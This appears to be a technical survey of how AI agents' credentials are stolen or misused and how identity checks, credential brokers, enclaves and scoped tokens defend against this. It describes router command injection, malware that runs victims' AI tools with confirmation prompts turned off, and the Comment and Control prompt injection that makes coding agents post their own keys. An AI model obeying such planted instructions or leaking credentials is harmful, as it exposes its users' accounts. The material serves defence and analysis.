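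For the second study, the researchers set up relays with known flaws or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. These drew more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts. Other people then built the relays into their own services, so the relays began carrying traffic from users who had never heard of the researchers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* puts the total at about 2 billion tokens and 13 gigabytes of traffic. That traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and those sessions exposed 99 credentials.

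The researchers could have altered commands in all 440 sessions. In 401 (91%), the agent was running commands without confirmation, so nobody could have refused the altered ones. That share probably doesn't hold for Codex users in general, since people who use cheap relays may be less careful than most. But for the users in these sessions, one stranger's weak password was enough to expose their keys, even if the router they chose was honest.

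### Checking the reply, or sealing the router

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that users could install themselves, using artificial attacks. The best was a filter that blocked downloads from unapproved sites and installations of unapproved packages. It stopped every simple attack and blocked 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time, for example by hosting the malicious program on an approved site. The second defence scored commands for suspicious features. It caught 89% of plain injections but about half of disguised ones, and flagged 6.7% of harmless commands. The third was a log, which helps after an attack but doesn't prevent one.

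In the same study, four agent programs almost always received an altered command in a valid form, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether the agents would carry it out. Fu and colleagues tested this with 400 malicious samples and four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The versions of the attack ranged from the crudest, in which the router replaced the model's whole reply with a malicious command, to the subtlest, in which it had the model write a new reply where the command seemed to belong. Without added safeguards, no agent stopped any version of the attack. A list of allowed commands and a review by a second model helped, but neither fully prevented the attacks.

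Model providers could sign their replies so that the agent could reject any that a router had changed. Crosley reports that the researchers knew of no major provider that does this. Signatures wouldn't prevent theft, because the router reads the secrets in the request before the provider signs anything. A credential broker helps more against theft because it keeps the key out of the conversation, so the router never receives it.

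Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, propose to take the plain text away from the router's operator. Their system, AEGIS, handles it inside an *enclave*, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. The hardware signs a statement of which code the enclave is running. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The operator publishes the enclave's code. The user, or the user's coding agent, inspects it and computes the fingerprint that the finished program should have.
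2. A small program on the user's machine checks the enclave's signed statement. If the fingerprint doesn't match, it sends nothing.
3. If it matches, the user's request travels encrypted into the enclave, which forwards it unchanged to a provider on a fixed list.
4. The operator's ordinary software chooses the account and receives the token count for billing, but sees the conversation only in encrypted form.

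In tests, this blocked code injection, including selective injection, and the theft of secrets from the conversation. The median delay for a small request was 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay without an enclave. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. Since a typical reply from a model took about a second, few users would notice the difference.

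The operator still learns the provider, the number of tokens, and the size and timing of each message. Xie and colleagues warn that an observer can reconstruct text from such patterns in a streamed reply. A random key is probably harder to recover this way than ordinary prose, because its characters can't be guessed from their context.

The design also assumes that the hardware is sound and that someone has inspected the enclave's code properly. The code is only 851 lines long, which makes inspection realistic. In a test with ten planted flaws, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. But a dishonest operator needs only one flaw that everybody misses, and ten flaws are too few to show that such inspections are reliable.

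The protection also ends at the service the enclave forwards to. One of the three services that the prototype can forward to is OpenRouter, which is itself a router and receives the conversation in plain text. Xie and colleagues leave the remedy, a chain in which each router checks the next, to future work. An operator who makes money from stolen keys has no reason to install AEGIS, so it will protect people only if they refuse to use routers that don't provide proof of the software they run.

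People who run their own router no longer have to trust a stranger with their keys, but the keys are still concentrated in one place. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the most widely used open-source router, that stole credentials and wallets. Vaughan reports that these versions were available for about 40 minutes and that LiteLLM has 95 million downloads a month. Liu and colleagues attribute the attack to a trick with package names, but Crosley traces it to a stolen publishing token. Crosley also describes a later flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user make a LiteLLM router send its provider keys to a server the user chose.

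### Theft from developers' machines

The attack on Nx, a tool that developers use to build and test software, began with the theft of one credential and led to the theft of thousands. Nx is installed about 6 million times a week through npm, a public registry of software packages. In *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner gives the Nx team's account of the attack. An attacker proposed a change to the Nx code and hid commands in the proposal's title. An automated check ran the title as part of a script that had permission to alter the repository. The attacker used this permission to start the publishing process with a modified script, which captured the team's npm token.

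On 26 August 2025 the attacker used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx directly to npm, where they stayed for four hours. These versions lacked the signature that would have shown they came from the team's own system, but npm installed unsigned packages. On each machine, the malware collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens, then posted them in a public repository it created under the victim's GitHub account.

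*The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025), from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 repositories. It treated each repository as one developer machine, which is approximate because some users ran the malware more than once and got several repositories. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* puts the number of users whose secrets became public at more than 1,700. Neither report's figures include machines where the malware collected secrets but failed to post them.

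GitHub took the repositories down quickly, but this did not disable the tokens in them. Wiz found that almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk, around 30 August. By then the attackers had used some of them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories and GitGuardian 10,767. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in the repositories it counted, of which 11,168 were valid.

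The attack became well known because the malware also used the victims' AI tools. It looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the machine, started them with their confirmation prompts turned off and asked them to list files that might contain secrets. This worked less well than the publicity suggests, and ordinary code that read tokens from their usual places did nearly all of the damage. GitGuardian found that the malware tried to use AI tools on 366 systems and got the list on only 95. In Wiz's sample, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini often could not search outside its working folder. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files taken with the help of AI, compared with more than 2,000 verified secrets overall.

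Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread in 2025 and 2026, stole npm and GitHub tokens and automatically used them to publish copies of itself in the packages its victims maintained, according to Ganesan. Anyone who installed one of those packages could become the next victim. The worm could spread this way because the publishing tokens lasted a long time and worked from any machine.

After the attack on Nx, the team stopped using npm tokens to publish. The registry now accepts Nx packages only from the team's automated build system, and a person must confirm each release with a second factor. A worm on a team member's laptop would find no publishing token to copy, but it could still take every other key on the machine.

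### Agents that publish their own secrets

Agents were at most helpers in the Nx attack, but in an attack called Comment and Control, the agent itself reveals the secret. Many projects run a coding agent automatically whenever someone reports a bug or proposes a change. The agent's keys are in environment variables on the machine that runs the job, and its task is to read text that strangers wrote.

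Security engineer Aonan Guan published the attack in April 2026. Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed that it worked against Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The attacker puts instructions in a title or comment on GitHub, and the agent finds its own keys and posts them where the attacker can read them. Because the secrets come back through GitHub, the attacker doesn't need a server to receive them, according to VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*.

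ThreatCluster's *Comment and Control* reproduces Guan's account, in which Gemini posted its complete API key in public and Google paid a $1,337 reward for the report. GitHub had given Copilot extra protection by filtering environment variables, scanning output for secrets and restricting network access, but Guan got past all three defences. GitHub had added the same kind of scanning to its MCP server in 2025, so this defence can miss a key as well as a salary. An agent can't post a key that isn't in its environment, whatever a stranger asks it to do.

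The creators of Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, launched an agent called Owockibot to build apps and gave it money to spend. The agent leaked the private keys to its hot wallet, a wallet whose keys are kept on an internet-connected machine. The experiment ended five days later, according to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The keys appeared in a GitHub repository, but nobody has established how they got there, so it is unclear whether someone tricked the agent or it made a mistake. Its owners could not revoke the keys, so they could only protect the money by moving it before someone else did.

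### What the counts of leaked secrets can show

Ganesan cites GitGuardian's 2026 survey, which found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. Leaked keys for AI services rose by 81%. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them valid.

A detector searches for text that looks like a credential. It can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, and it can flag a made-up example as a real key. For some types of key, it can also test with the service whether the key still works. The 2,117 that passed this check are much stronger evidence than the 24,008 detected, because they show that people published working credentials in MCP configuration files at least 2,117 times.

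About 9% of the secrets found in public MCP files were valid, compared with about half of those stolen through Nx. The Nx malware took secrets from machines where people were using them that day, whereas a public file may contain a key that its owner cancelled long ago or never used. The difference therefore isn't evidence that MCP users replace their keys faster.

The survey also can't be used to determine how many of these keys have been stolen or what a thief could do with them. A valid key might allow anything from reading weather data to controlling a company's servers. The 81% rise may partly reflect growth in the number of people using AI services, in which case the risk to each user may not have grown.

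The survey also covers only one kind of exposure. In SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026), McDaniel, who works on GitGuardian's reports, defines a leaked secret as one that someone other than the application can reach. By that definition, a key that passes through a router in plain text has also leaked, but searching GitHub won't find it.

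## Impersonating an agent that is identified only by software

When an AI agent sends a request, the service can check only the data it receives, so an impostor needs to send data that passes the same checks. How hard that is depends on what evidence the service accepts.

### What a relying party can check

Suppose a travel company runs an agent that books hotel rooms, and a hotel gives that agent a discount. The hotel's website could ask the caller for any of four kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest.

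| What the caller presents | What an impostor needs | What a successful check proves |
|---|---|---|
| A claimed name | The name, which is usually public | Somebody wrote that name |
| A secret, such as an API key | A copy of the secret | The caller has the secret |
| A signature on a fresh message, made with a key stored in software | A copy of the private key, or control of the machine where it is stored | Somebody who can use the key signed this message |
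| A token from a trusted issuer | A copy of the token, and of the agent's private key if the issuer tied the token to one; or the issuer's own signing key | Somebody with the issuer's key signed the statements in the token, and it has not expired |

Browsers and automated programs send a label called the *user-agent string* with each web request, and a programmer can fake it with one line of code. The label helps a website recognise honest callers, but the hotel shouldn't give anyone a discount because of it.

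An API key blocks callers who don't have it, but any service that handles the request in plain text can copy the key. If the agent instead signs each request with a private key, those services never receive that key, and a thief who breaks into the recipient's database finds only the public key. An attacker who controls the agent's machine can still impersonate the agent, and may not even need to copy the private key, because the attacker can sign messages there.

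A token lets the hotel accept an agent it has never dealt with. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, in which the issuer checks a program's properties before giving it a short-lived credential. The token can then identify the company running the program, which a signature alone doesn't do.

Tokens give the hotel the most information, but they are not always harder to steal. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (Khandavilli, 2026), a conference talk promoting hardware protection for agents, notes that if the token is a bearer secret, "whoever holds it is the agent". Tying the token to a key pair doesn't always help, because the private key is often stored on the same machine as the token.

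### Why a copy passes the check

All of these methods have a common weakness when the agent's identity exists only in software. Let *D* be all the data that the host computer can read when the agent logs in, including its keys, tokens, settings and program code. The service sends a fresh challenge *n*, and the agent's software computes a response

*r* = *f*(*D*, *n*).

The service accepts the caller if its check *V*(*n*, *r*) succeeds. A thief with a copy of *D* can compute the response *f*(*D*, *n*) to any challenge, even a fresh one. The check then receives the same input as it would from the real agent, so it must give the same result.

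Encrypting the key on disk doesn't change this, because an agent that works without a person present must be able to decrypt its own key. Whatever it needs to do that is also part of *D*. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also run many copies of the agent at once, and that nobody can enforce a single instance without tying it to hardware.

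The argument is only that a better challenge cannot distinguish a copy from the original once somebody has copied everything. It doesn't imply that theft is easy or likely, and a well-protected server may never lose its keys.

Data that changes with use is a partial exception. Some OAuth services replace a *refresh token*, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, each time the program presents it. If a thief uses a stolen refresh token first, the real agent's next attempt fails, which shows that two parties hold the same token. The service can't determine which is the thief, so it has to cut off both and ask the owner to log in again. While the real agent is idle, the thief can continue unnoticed.

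### What limits the use of a copy

Short key lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. A one-hour key copied at a random moment will work for another 30 minutes on average. That limit would have helped greatly after the Nx theft, when most of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked a day later, but half an hour is enough time to empty a wallet. The agent also has to prove its identity to get the next key. If it does so with data stored on the same machine, the thief can copy that data too and keep renewing. Malicious software that remains on the machine can take each new key as it arrives.

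A service can restrict a key to certain internet addresses. A thief who copies the key to a laptop elsewhere fails this check, even though the signature is valid. The check uses something outside *D*, so the copying argument doesn't apply to it directly. However, an attacker who controls the agent's machine can send requests through it. The restriction is also hard to maintain for agents that move between platforms, as *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts they will.

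**Behavioural monitoring.** A service can look for unusual requests, such as an agent that normally books hotels suddenly asking for customer records. The difficulty is that almost all requests are genuine. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from an impostor, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine requests. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00095,

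or about one in 1,050. Agents make this harder than most software does, because the same model can act differently on the same input, so the service has no precise pattern to compare against. An impostor who makes only ordinary-looking requests may raise no alarm at all.

These measures are still worth having, because a stolen key that works for 30 minutes, from one network, for ordinary purchases is far less useful to an attacker than one that works anywhere for a year. A service that can reverse a transaction also has time to act on an alarm, but an alarm about a cryptocurrency payment may come too late.

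### How signed web requests work

Many websites still rely on the user-agent string to recognise automated visitors. Agents that work with one another often also publish a description file. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the version used in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. This file, called an *Agent Card*, lists the agent's capabilities and how others should authenticate to it, and other agents use it to decide whether to give the agent work.

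An agent can write a false card as easily as a false browser label. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could attract most of the available tasks by advertising false capabilities, without breaking any authentication. Signing the card would show that nobody had altered it afterward, but its author could still have lied about the agent's capabilities.

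HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024, attaches a signature to the web request itself. Web Bot Auth, a proposal from engineers at Cloudflare and Google, applies it to automated visitors:

1. The agent's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory on its own web domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software builds a text *b* from selected parts of the request, such as the name of the website. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key, and often a random number used only once.
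3. The software computes *s* = Sign(private key, *b*) and sends *s* with the request, along with a list of the parts it covers and the address of the directory.
4. The website fetches the public key, rebuilds *b* from the request it received, and checks that Verify(public key, *b*, *s*) holds and that the signature has not expired. If it remembers the random numbers it has seen, it can also reject a repeat.

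An impostor can no longer pass as the travel company's agent by typing its name. Someone who records a signed request to the hotel can't use it at another website, because the signed text includes the name of the hotel's website.

The signature protects only the listed parts of the request. If the list leaves out the body, anyone who relays the request could change the dates of a booking without invalidating the signature. The website also has to trust the directory, since an attacker who takes over the operator's domain can publish a different key there.

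Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same method for shopping. Visa lists the keys of agents it has approved, and merchants check each request against that list. This gives a merchant a reason to trust an agent from a company it has never heard of. The signed text includes a marker that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send signed information about the customer and the payment, linked to the request by a shared random number.

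The talk *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* argues that Visa's protocol can prove who an agent claims to be but not what code it is running. Its speaker has a stake in the hardware remedy, but the criticism follows from how signatures work. A valid signature shows the merchant only that somebody used an approved key. If the operator signs for all its customers with one key, anyone who steals that key can impersonate every copy of the agent. The signature also doesn't show that the customer wanted the purchase, unless the customer signed something too. The protocol identifies the agent to the merchant, but the agent also needs to verify the merchant to pay safely.

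### Amazon and the agent in an ordinary browser

Signing requests is voluntary, and an operator who expects a website to block their agent has a reason not to sign its requests. Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over a dispute of this kind since November 2025.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon when its user asks. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for where to go next. The browser then contacts Amazon directly, so Amazon receives requests from the user's own computer, with the user's own login.

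According to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray's account of the case, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize the product to use its store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity disguised the assistant as a normal Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

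Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered Amazon likely to win because Amazon had not authorized the access, whether or not its customers had. The injunction never took effect, because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

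The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, which the judges read as meaning a person. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The judges concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an AI browser.

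The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts a shop from there. The judges also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead.

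Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The case is back in the district court, and no court has finally decided whether Perplexity may send its assistant into the store.

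Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. If Muse doesn't identify itself, Amazon evidently has other ways to recognise at least some of the agent's visits.

A signature would settle part of this dispute, because Amazon would know which requests came from Comet's assistant. But Amazon could then block all of them, so Perplexity has little reason to sign unless shops agree to admit agents that do. Requiring every visitor to sign would shut out ordinary customers, whose browsers don't send signatures. A website therefore can't assume that an unsigned request comes from a person.

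### When the issuer's key is stolen

A token is only as trustworthy as the issuer's signing key. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

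Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. With a copy, the attackers could write a token naming any user they chose and sign it. The forged tokens should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, its email service also accepted the consumer key for business and government accounts. The attackers didn't need the victims' passwords because the tokens were signed with a genuine Microsoft key and so passed the signature check.

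The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated the breach. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after the manual process caused an outage, and had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active. The State Department discovered the breach through detailed email logs that it paid extra for, and told Microsoft. When the board published its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the attackers had obtained the key.

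A thief who steals an agent's key can impersonate that agent and any others that share the key. A thief who steals an issuer's key can create valid identities for any agent the issuer may vouch for. Changing users' passwords would not have stopped Storm-0558, because the attackers never used them. Microsoft had to make its services reject the stolen key.

Two simple checks would have blocked these forgeries: rejecting keys past their intended lifetime and accepting each key only for the accounts it was meant to cover. Neither would detect someone who stole a current key and used it only for those accounts. A service could detect that by asking the issuer whether it had issued each token, but this delays every request and fails if the attacker also controls the issuer's records.

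### A simulation of identity checks

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested several of these checks on simulated agents from different organisations. The agents handled student records, such as grades and financial aid. Each agent had a private key, and its identifier was a fingerprint of the matching public key. Its organisation's *certificate authority*, the issuer in this design, signed a certificate that tied the identifier to the organisation.

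The researchers ran 14 attacks, most of them 75 times (five wordings on five language models, with three repetitions). They then added the checks one group at a time. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had been stopped. The table shows eight of the attacks.

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Check aimed at the attack | Stopped with that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no key asks for a student's grades | 20% | Signature | 100% |
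| A certificate comes from an unknown authority | 53% | Certificate | 100% |
| A certificate has expired | 54% | Certificate | 100% |
| An authority vouches for another organisation's agent | 75% | Certificate | 100% |
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | Approved configuration | 100% |
| Someone replaces one of the agent's tools | 79% | Approved configuration | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's standing instructions | 27% | Approved configuration | 100% |
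| A document contains a hidden instruction | 51% | None | 52% with all checks on |

Without identity checks, the outsider failed only when the model happened to refuse. Once the system required a signature, ordinary program code rejected the outsider's requests before they reached the model. We can infer little about current agents from the 20% figure, because the models were old or small, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The 100% figure doesn't depend on the model, but it is unsurprising, since a program that rejects every unsigned request will reject an outsider who cannot sign.

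The expired certificate and the authority vouching for another organisation resemble the two failures that Storm-0558 exploited. The simulation suggests that a model can't make up for missing checks of this kind. The checks add very little delay, about 174 microseconds in total for a request with one tool call. Genuine tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%).

The results depend on private keys staying private. In the attack that Nguyen and Husain call a "stolen certificate", they used a certificate from an authority that the organisations did not trust. They argue that a thief with a real certificate but no private key would fail. This follows from how signatures work, but they didn't measure it. They didn't test a thief who has both. Such a thief would pass the signature and certificate checks until somebody revoked the certificate, and the system has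 no way to detect the theft on its own. Nguyen and Husain also left out key replacement and did not measure recovery time.

The whole simulation ran as one program, so the signatures never crossed a network. A real system would also have to notify every organisation of revoked certificates, and a stolen key would keep working at any organisation that had not yet been notified.

### A valid identity on an altered program

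The swapped model in the simulation had a valid identity, because changing the model doesn't change the agent's key or certificate. The replacement, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the job it was given, so its behaviour raised no suspicion, and nothing stopped the attack in any trial until the researchers added a configuration check. The same problem affects tokens that an issuer gives to a running program. Otsuka and colleagues note that such a token authenticates the container, the package in which the program runs, but doesn't guarantee what the program will do next.

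AgentDID is designed to make an agent prove more about its current state. Each agent has a *decentralized identifier*, a name linked to a public key through a blockchain, so other agents can look up the key without relying on one company's directory. An issuer signs statements about the agent, such as what it can do. To check them, another agent sends a fresh random number, and the first agent signs the statements together with that number. The other agent also asks for evidence of the first agent's current state, such as its context and workload.

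Xu and colleagues tested this on an Ethereum test network and report delays of a few seconds and costs below one dollar. Their design assumes that whoever creates the agent's keys and whoever issues the statements both act correctly. The signature needs only the agent's private key, so anyone who copies the key can produce it. The questions about the agent's state might expose a thief who has only the key, but someone who has copied the whole agent could probably answer them.

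Nguyen and Husain check the program more directly. In the version they released, the agent's certificate authority can put the approved model, the list of tools and a fingerprint of the standing instructions into the agent's identity token. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation compares that report with the token. This reveals changes to the agent on an otherwise honest machine.

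The machine that runs the agent also generates that report. An attacker who controls the machine can run a different model and still produce a validly signed report naming the approved one. Detecting this would require a hardware-generated report that the attacker cannot falsify, which Nguyen and Husain did not implement.

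## Limiting what a delegated login can do

An agent that proves its identity perfectly may still follow instructions planted in text it reads, and a thief may still copy its keys. Software defences for accounts therefore keep secrets away from the agent where possible and limit what each remaining token allows.

### Adding the secret outside the agent

A credential broker holds an account's secret and adds it to a request only after the request has left the agent. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe one such broker, Corvic Security Vault. They work for Corvic, the company that built it. An administrator first registers a connection to each outside service, giving its web address, the secret and the place in a request where the secret belongs. A request then takes this route:

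1. The agent gets a list of connection names, such as "GitHub", without the secrets.
2. The model picks a connection and writes the request.
3. The agent's code, which runs in a sandbox, sends the request without a secret.
4. The broker compares the destination with the address registered for that connection. If they match, it adds the secret. Otherwise the request goes out without one.
5. The service's reply returns to the agent.

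This stops attacks such as Comment and Control, in which the agent gives away its own key. It also keeps the key out of the conversation, which a dishonest router can read. Because the destination is fixed, an attacker can't get the key by persuading the agent to send a request to the attacker's server.

Kenney and colleagues tested the broker on 27 September 2026 in two experiments, one with a connection to GitHub and the other with a connection to FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The test code searched for secrets in environment variables, 12 common file locations and its own outgoing requests. It also contacted echo services, which send back whatever they receive and so would reveal any secret the broker added by mistake. All 16 probes gave the result the researchers had specified beforehand. GitHub accepted a request as authenticated although the code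 had no key, and OpenAI's server rejected one for lack of a key.

The FRED connection failed because the broker was set to put the key in a request header, but FRED requires it in the web address. FRED responded that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately from the 16 probes and call it a functional failure with a secure outcome, because nothing leaked. The failure also makes the FRED experiment weaker evidence, because FRED's response doesn't show whether the broker attached a key at all, and a broker that never attaches a key won't leak one to an echo service. The GitHub experiment doesn't have this problem, since the login succeeded.

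Sixteen hand-picked probes can show that the design works in ordinary conditions, but not how often it fails. The researchers did not test an approved address that redirects the request elsewhere, or an approved service that an attacker has taken over. They also did not check how the vault encrypts its secrets or who inside the company can read them. These questions matter because a broker collects many customers' secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, which disclosed in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets its users had stored there.

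The researchers also rated eight threats before and after adding a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact for a score of up to 25. The scores are based on their judgement, not on measurements. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4 and that for prompt injection from 25 to 12, but the score for over-broad permissions fell only from 20 to 15. A token that can delete a repository can still do so when a broker attaches it to a request. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, a planted bug report led an agent to publish private data. Every request went to GitHub, so a broker would have added the login to each one.

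### Naming the user and the agent

Narrower permissions have to come from the token itself. OAuth has an extension called *token exchange*, in which a program trades one token for another that fits the next task better. Suppose Maria asks an agent to file her travel expenses. The agent sends the authorization server, which issues tokens for her company, a *subject token* that represents Maria and an *actor token* that identifies the agent. The server checks both and returns a new token with these statements:

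- subject: Maria
- actor: the expenses agent
- recipient: the expenses service
- scope: submit a claim

The expenses service can now apply a rule that Maria may approve claims but her agent may only submit them. Its records show both names. South describes this as a move from impersonation to delegation.

Naming a token's recipient also stops a thief or a dishonest service from using the token at a different service. This protection fails if services pass tokens along. The draft standard *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) therefore says that tools should not forward the token they received from the agent. To call another service, a tool should exchange that token for a new one.

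The same draft recommends a stricter version, the *transaction token*, for services that consist of many small programs. If those programs pass an ordinary access token to one another, an attacker who finds it in a log or crash report can start a new transaction, perhaps with a larger amount. A transaction token expires quickly and is valid only for one transaction with fixed details, so an attacker can't use it with a different amount.

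None of this helps when a stranger's text misleads the agent. The token will correctly name Maria and her agent even if a planted email prompted the claim.

### Permissions that name the object

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label, such as "read and write repositories", that usually covers everything of that kind the user owns. The Rich Authorization Requests extension replaces the label with a structured description. A coding agent could ask to read one named repository and comment on its bug reports, and the user would see exactly that on the consent page. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by NIST, the US government's standards agency, explains that dissatisfaction with fixed, coarse scopes led to this extension.

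Such a token would have stopped the leak in the GitHub demonstration. The agent might still have followed the instructions in the planted bug report, but GitHub would have denied it access to the private repositories. This defence is more reliable than a warning in the prompt because it works even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

Limiting a delegated login depends on the service offering fine-grained permissions and on the program requesting only those it needs. A developer who doesn't know in advance which repositories an agent will need may request access to all of them. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* identifies this as a basic difficulty, because an agent often discovers what it needs only after it starts work.

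Fernández-Fernández proposes to check every request instead of relying on a permission granted at the start. The paper defines a request as

*q* = (*id*, *α*, *res*, *c*, *pid*, *n*, *t*),

which lists the agent, the action, the resource, the circumstances, the version of the policy that applies, a random number used once and a time. The agent supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the service that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Here the statement is that this particular request satisfies the policy. A thief can't reuse the proof for another action, because the action is part of what it proves.

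The prototype implements only part of this and leaves out the circumstances *c*. The paper also identifies an open problem with any advance check, which is how to ensure that the agent's software then carries out the same action the service approved.

### A token stolen at 10:00

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties an access token to a key pair. The program creates the key pair and proves to the authorization server that it controls the private key. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key, *h* = H(*pk*), in the token. With each request, the program sends a signature *s* on a message *m* that contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The service accepts the request only if H(*pk*) = *h* and Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) holds.

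Suppose an agent's token is valid until 11:00, and a thief copies it from a log file at 10:00. If it is an ordinary bearer token, the thief can use it from any computer until 11:00. The owner may notice and revoke it sooner, but some services check only the token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. Those services will keep accepting it until it expires.

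If the token is tied to a key that the thief doesn't have, the request at 10:01 fails. The thief can't sign *m* with that key, and the fingerprint of any other key won't match *h*. A thief who also recorded one of the agent's signatures could attach it to another request of the same type to the same address, even with different contents, because the signature doesn't cover them. The attack works only while the signature is recent, and a service that stores the unique numbers will reject any signature it has already received.

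Now suppose the agent keeps its private key in a file on the same machine, and the thief can read that file too. At 10:01 the thief signs a new message, the service's checks pass, and the token works until 11:00, just as the bearer token did. If the thief also copied a refresh token, the access may last much longer. Storing the key in a chip that never releases it would prevent the copying, although malicious software on the machine could still use the chip to sign messages.

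DPoP's usefulness therefore depends on where the token is stolen. It would stop someone who sees the token in a router or a log, but never sees the key, from using it. It would have done much less against the Nx malware, which ran on developers' machines and could read their files. This is consistent with NIST's assessment that DPoP can mitigate many cases of token theft.

Requirements of this kind already exist for high-risk services. South points to FAPI, a set of OpenID Foundation rules for banking and other such services, which requires tokens to be tied to a key through DPoP or a similar method. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from theft and misuse.

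### Delegation that can only narrow

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. If each passes on its full token, even the least trustworthy agent gets as much authority as the one the user chose. The usual remedy is *attenuation*, where each delegation may reduce authority but never add to it.

Write a grant as *g* = (*P*, *T*, *D*), where *P* is the set of permitted actions, *T* the period in which the grant is valid and *D* the set of services it may contact. An agent with the parent grant may create a child grant only if

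*P*(child) ⊆ *P*(parent), *T*(child) ⊆ *T*(parent) and *D*(child) ⊆ *D*(parent).

If each agent can pass on only permissions it has, the last agent can't have a permission that the user did not give to the first, however long the chain gets.

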